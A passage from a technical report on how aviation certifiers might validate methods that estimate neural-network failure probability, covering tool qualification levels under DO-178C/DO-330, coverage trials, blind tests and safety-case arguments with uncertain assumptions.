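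The closest match to the statistical case is the 2025 audit catalogue from TRUSTIFAI, an Austrian organisation that audits AI systems. It requires statistical tests on independently sampled data, so successive frames cannot count as separate tests. An audit against the catalogue could give a certifier useful evidence, but it does not bind any aviation authority.

### Whether any authority has accepted the newer methods

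There seems to be no published case of an authority accepting a topological measure, or a learned estimate of failure probability, as a means of compliance for a high-criticality function. The closest example for learned estimators is the surrogate of Moss and colleagues, but it only supplemented the conventional procedures.

Applicants can still propose these methods despite the lack of a precedent. EASA says it will complete its list of means of compliance using industrial standards, discussions within certification projects, and research such as MLEAP. The MLEAP consortium encourages applicants to propose their own methods but reminds them that they remain accountable for the result. An applicant could therefore propose a topological coverage measure for one aircraft. If the measure were to replace other verification, the tool that computes it would also need qualification, and the applicant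 would have to show that a good score is associated with fewer dangerous errors in use.

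## How to validate a reliability assessment method

A method that estimates a network's failure probability can itself be wrong. Aviation has a procedure, called tool qualification, for checking the software that carries out such a method, but it mainly shows that the software meets its requirements. Showing that those requirements describe a sound estimate is harder and takes a different kind of test.

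### Tool qualification

Developers of airborne software follow the guideline DO-178C, and its companion, DO-330, covers the tools they use to write or check that software. In Europe the two are called ED-12C and ED-215. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-330 as a method of qualifying tools. A team must qualify any tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a step in DO-178C if nobody verifies the tool's output. *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing by the vendor LDRA, quotes DO-178C as requiring that the tool provide "confidence at least equivalent" to that of the step it replaces.

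The amount of work depends on how much harm a tool error could do and on the software's assurance level. *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* lists the resulting tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: produces part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
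| Criterion 2: automates a check, and its result also justifies reducing other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: automates a check and replaces only that check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains why the second row is stricter than the third. DO-178C uses several filters to catch errors, and a team that claims the wider credit removes one of them. A program that compares source code with a coding standard replaces only that comparison, so it falls under criterion 3. For the runway finder, a surrogate that let the team fly 3,000 test approaches instead of 300,000 would presumably fall under criterion 2 and need TQL-4 if the function were at level A or B.

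At TQL-4, the developers must describe everything the tool does and verify the tool against that description. Pothon says that if they lack the documents for this, the applicant can still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but can claim credit only for what the tool checks directly. The team would then still have to fly the 300,000 approaches, though it could report the surrogate's estimate alongside them.

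An estimator fits this scheme awkwardly. Testers can check whether a code checker raises an alarm on a file with a known violation, but they can't check a reliability estimate for a real runway finder the same way because nobody knows its true reliability. The estimate can also be wrong when the program meets its requirements. For example, a program may add up cells exactly as Dong and colleagues specify, but use data that don't follow the operational profile. DO-330 allows for this problem by requiring the tool's user to review whether the requirements are complete and relevant to the credit claimed. But a reviewer needs statistical evidence to judge that, and the procedures Pothon describes are reviews, analyses and tests of ordinary software.

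A surrogate is also a learned component, and engineers refit it for every network they assess. Qualifying one fitted surrogate would give little assurance about the next, so engineers would have to qualify the fitting procedure. The Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS) adds in a discussion paper that, for a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4, the tools used to build or verify it also need qualification unless someone verifies their output. For a surrogate at TQL-4, that could include the machine-learning library that fits it.

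Developers of proof tools may be able to avoid such problems by having the tool write out a certificate of each proof, which a separate program then checks. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) investigated this approach in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a NASA report. The developers could qualify the checker and leave the more complicated tool unqualified. An estimate of failure probability has no such certificate. The nearest equivalent is probably an independent confirmation run on fresh cases, which also accounts for most of the testing cost.

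A tool's operational requirements must be complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent, as FAS (2020) notes. For example, testers can verify the requirement "the upper limit shall hold in at least 95% of assessments", but not "the tool shall estimate reliability accurately".

### Tests against a known answer

The most direct test uses a system whose failure probability the testers already know. Moss and colleagues tried their surrogate on three artificial problems and came within 1% of the true value each time. Artificial failure regions may be easier to find than real ones, so testers could also plant a fault in a real network. For example, they could make the runway finder return a position ten metres off whenever the simulated sun is in a narrow band of the sky, which happens on 1 approach in 20,000. If the finder was previously correct on those approaches, the fault adds 5 in 100,000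 to *p*. A good method should detect the increase even if its users don't know where the fault is.

The Siemens challenge would allow a similar test of the cell model. The published upper bound for that network was 0.490%, but its error on ordinary test data was 1.8%. Anyone with the program that generated the data could draw 10,000 new points and count the errors. The bound implies at most about 49 errors, while the test error implies about 180. Chance would typically shift either count by only 7 to 13, so the result could show which figure is right.

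### How often a stated limit holds

One accurate estimate may be luck. If a method states its upper limits at 95% confidence, the true value should lie below the limit in at least 95% of assessments. To check this, testers draw a new problem with a known answer, run the whole method, record whether the limit held, and repeat. A limit that holds only 95% of the time survives *n* independent trials with probability 0.95ⁿ:

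$$0.95^{58}\approx 0.051,\qquad 0.95^{59}\approx 0.048$$

If the limit holds in all of 59 independent trials, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that it holds at least 95% of the time. A limit that held exactly 95% of the time would hold in all of 58 trials with a probability of about 5.1%, and in all of 59 with a probability of about 4.8%, so 59 is the smallest number that supports the claim. This is the same zero-failure bound used for images, except that each trial is a whole assessment. A plan that allows one miss needs 93 trials.

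Dong and colleagues state their limits at 97.5% confidence, which would take 119 trials to check. Those trials would take about three and a half days of computing for the two-number Siemens problem, at 42 minutes per assessment, and about 230 days on one machine for the CIFAR-10 photographs, at 47 hours each. They report one result for each of three synthetic data sets, and on all three the limit lay below the ordinary test error. Even if the limit had held all three times, this would only show that it holds at least 37% of the time.

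The 59-trial test allows no misses, so a method whose limit holds exactly 95% of the time, as claimed, passes only about once in 20 attempts. A certifier might prefer to require evidence that the limit holds at least 90% of the time, using 200 trials and allowing up to 12 misses. The same method would pass that test about four times in five.

Coverage alone isn't enough to validate a method, because an upper bound of 100% always holds. The bounds that Tuci and colleagues calculated were all above the measured gaps, but about ten times too large. Testers should therefore also record how far each bound lies above the true value.

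Validation trials need to cover different networks, data and kinds of failure. Running a method 59 times on one network, with new random samples each time, tests only the effect of the sampling. If the method takes its labels from the network under test, the same wrong labels may recur in every run. Even with varied trials, the result applies only to problems like the ones the testers sampled.

### Predictions made blind

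Researchers who choose the networks, the data and the formula can easily end up with a combination that makes their method look better than it is. Suppose 33 worthless measures each have a 5% chance of looking useful on a particular set of networks. If they are independent, the chance that at least one looks useful is 82%. That figure doesn't apply to the 33 combinations that Ballester and colleagues tried, because those were related and some were clearly informative. But a combination chosen after seeing the results still needs a fresh test.

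In a blind test, someone other than the researchers picks the networks and measures their error rates, and the researchers submit their predictions before they see the results. An authority could keep a few dozen networks for this purpose. The closest published example seems to be the 2020 competition that supplied Ballester's networks, because the entrants hadn't chosen the networks. Corneanu and colleagues ran a partly blind test when they left a whole data set out of the fit.

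A trial of a reliability assessment method should include a simple baseline, such as a formula based on the network's depth or a count of errors on a few dozen labelled images. A topological measure that can't outperform these baselines has no use in a certificate, however well it correlates with the network's error.

### Settings, rare errors and outside teams

Many methods have settings that theory doesn't fix. For one network in Tan and colleagues' study, changing how they measured distance changed a rank correlation from 0.85 to −0.31. Dong and colleagues varied the size of the regions for their COVID-19 tool and found that its estimated reliability fell as the regions grew. They say this is intuitive because a larger disturbance brings more uncertainty. A certifier may find it less reassuring, because the tool and its patients stayed the same and only the assessor's setting changed.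 Without a strong argument for one size, the applicant should report the estimates for every defensible size and claim only the worst.

A method that works for common errors can fail for rare ones. Checking a low estimate directly takes millions of labelled runs, which is why many published checks involve error rates near 1 in 100. Feng and colleagues could check a far lower crash rate because all of their 234 million ordinary runs were simulated. A less demanding check uses an artificial system with a planted fault. As testers reduce the fault's rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, the method's estimates should fall in proportion.

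Replication by an outside team sometimes reveals problems that the original researchers missed. When Tan and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on fractal dimension, they found that the learning rate could explain much of the measure's apparent success. Dong and colleagues have published their code, networks and data, so others can rerun the cell model. A second team could learn more by writing its own program from the published description, because a difference between the results could reveal steps that the description leaves open. Matching results would not rule out an error, since both programs could share a wrong assumption. Pothon's *Dissimilar tools* analyses whether using dissimilar tools can change the qualification level that a team needs.

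The next table applies these tests to the main families of methods. Its middle columns summarise what researchers have reported. The last column is this report's own assessment, and publications not considered here may fill some of the gaps.

| Method family | Quantity estimated | Main assumption | Validation published | Validation missing (assessment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | Upper limit on *p* | Tests are independent draws from use, with correct labels | Mathematical proof | Evidence that a given test set meets the assumption |
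| Conservative Bayesian inference | Confidence that *p* meets a target | The assessor's prior belief is justified | Proofs and worked examples | A record of how often such beliefs turned out true |
| Reliability assessment model | *p*, from expected use and robustness | Each cell has one true label, and the data follow use | Three synthetic data sets; agreement with plain sampling on a medical tool | Known answers, coverage, outside reproduction |
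| Surrogates and importance sampling | *p* in simulation | The search has reached every important failure region | Artificial problems; 234 million ordinary traffic runs | Hidden faults, coverage, comparison with real operation |
| Label-free estimators | Average error on new data | The signal relates to errors as it did before | Experiments on benchmark data | Accuracy far below 1% |
| Set-based verification | Whether, or in what share of a region, a property holds | Engineers have specified the right property and region | Proofs, mostly for small networks | A link from volume to failures in use |
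| Topological comparison of data and model | Match in shape, or gaps in coverage | The shape of the data reflects the task | Stability theorem; a molecule of known structure | Evidence that a better score means fewer dangerous errors |
| Topological predictors of error | Generalisation gap, or a ranking of networks | New data come from the training distribution | Competition networks; a repeated experiment | Blind trials against simple predictors; rare errors |
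| Generalisation bounds | Upper limit on the gap | Training examples are independent | Proofs; comparison with measured gaps | Limits tight enough for rare errors |
| Redundancy and monitors | Joint failures, or errors that escape the monitor | The overlap between failures is known | Error correlations, mostly for language models | Joint failures counted for the actual pair in use |

### From an estimate to a safety argument

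Even a well-tested estimate is only one piece of evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Dong and colleagues wrote templates for such arguments and worked through parts of them for their simulated underwater robot. The argument leads from the whole robot down to one number:

1. The top claim is that the robot is acceptably safe. Since that is vague, they replace it with the claim that the robot meets all its safety requirements, and a side-claim explains why meeting them is enough.
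2. A hazard analysis helps to supply the requirements. Experts take each flow of data and ask what would happen if a value were late, wrong or missing. A wrong label sent to the obstacle-avoidance software, for instance, could bring the robot too close to a pipe.
3. A fault tree, which is a diagram of how component failures combine, turns the tolerable probability of that outcome into a limit for the network.
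4. The claim about object detection splits into four functions: classifying an object, locating it, doing both in time and tracking it afterwards.
5. For classification, the claim is that the error probability per inference is below the required limit at a stated confidence.
6. Four further arguments support this number, one for each step of the model (dividing the input space, estimating use, checking the cells and combining the results).

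To apply the third step to the runway finder, suppose dangerous landings must not exceed 1 in 10 million approaches, and a satellite cross-check misses 1 wrong position in 100. If those misses are unrelated to the network's errors, the network can be wrong on at most 1 approach in 100,000.

In these templates, every modelling assumption becomes a side-claim that needs its own justification. This is probably their most useful feature for a certifier, who can see the gap in the argument if an applicant can't show that the data follow the operational profile. The templates also define an input as the image in which an object first comes into view, so a hundred frames of the same pipe don't count as a hundred tests.

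Dong and colleagues develop the argument only for classification and leave the other three functions to later work. They suggest setting the system's overall target to match human divers and remote operators, but warn that data on how often those people fail may be lacking. Dong and colleagues' templates show where numbers are needed, but each applicant still has to supply most of them.

### Doubt about the assumptions

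The side-claims are uncertain, and this uncertainty should weaken the final claim. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, analyse the causes of uncertainty in assurance arguments and propose extensions to conventional safety assurance. They expect the combined extensions to only partly close the gap with conventional systems.

Doubt about a method's assumptions limits how sure an assessor can be of its result. Suppose a method puts the runway finder's error probability below 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, provided its assumptions hold, and the assessor is 90% sure that they do. If we treat both percentages as degrees of belief, the assessor can be only 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, sure of the limit on this evidence. More samples could raise the 95% to nearly 100%, but the product would never exceed 90%. Even small doubts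 add up across several assumptions. Dong and colleagues list seven, and an assessor who is 99% sure of each may be only 93% sure of all seven together. The assessor could then be only about 91% sure of a limit stated at 97.5% confidence.

The assessor can also express the doubt by widening the limit. If the assumptions fail, some cruder claim may survive, such as the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 independent tests support. Let *d* be the doubt about the assumptions, *u* the method's limit and *v* the cruder one. Leaving aside the confidence attached to each limit, the probability that the next image is wrong is at most

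$$(1-d)\,u+d\,v$$

A doubt of 10% raises the limit from 1 in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000, and a doubt of 1% raises it to about 2 in 100,000. If there is no cruder claim to fall back on, *v* is 1, and a doubt of 1% raises the limit to just over 1 in 100. An applicant with a sophisticated estimate therefore has good reason to run a few thousand plain tests as well.

This formula is an illustration that no authority prescribes, and the value it needs for *d* may be hard to justify. Some researchers use subjective logic to carry doubt through a whole safety argument. It separates missing evidence from contrary evidence by giving each claim three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. An untested assumption might get 0.2, 0 and 0.8, whereas one with strong evidence on both sides might get 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The first needs more tests, and the second needs a different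 method or a narrower operational design domain.
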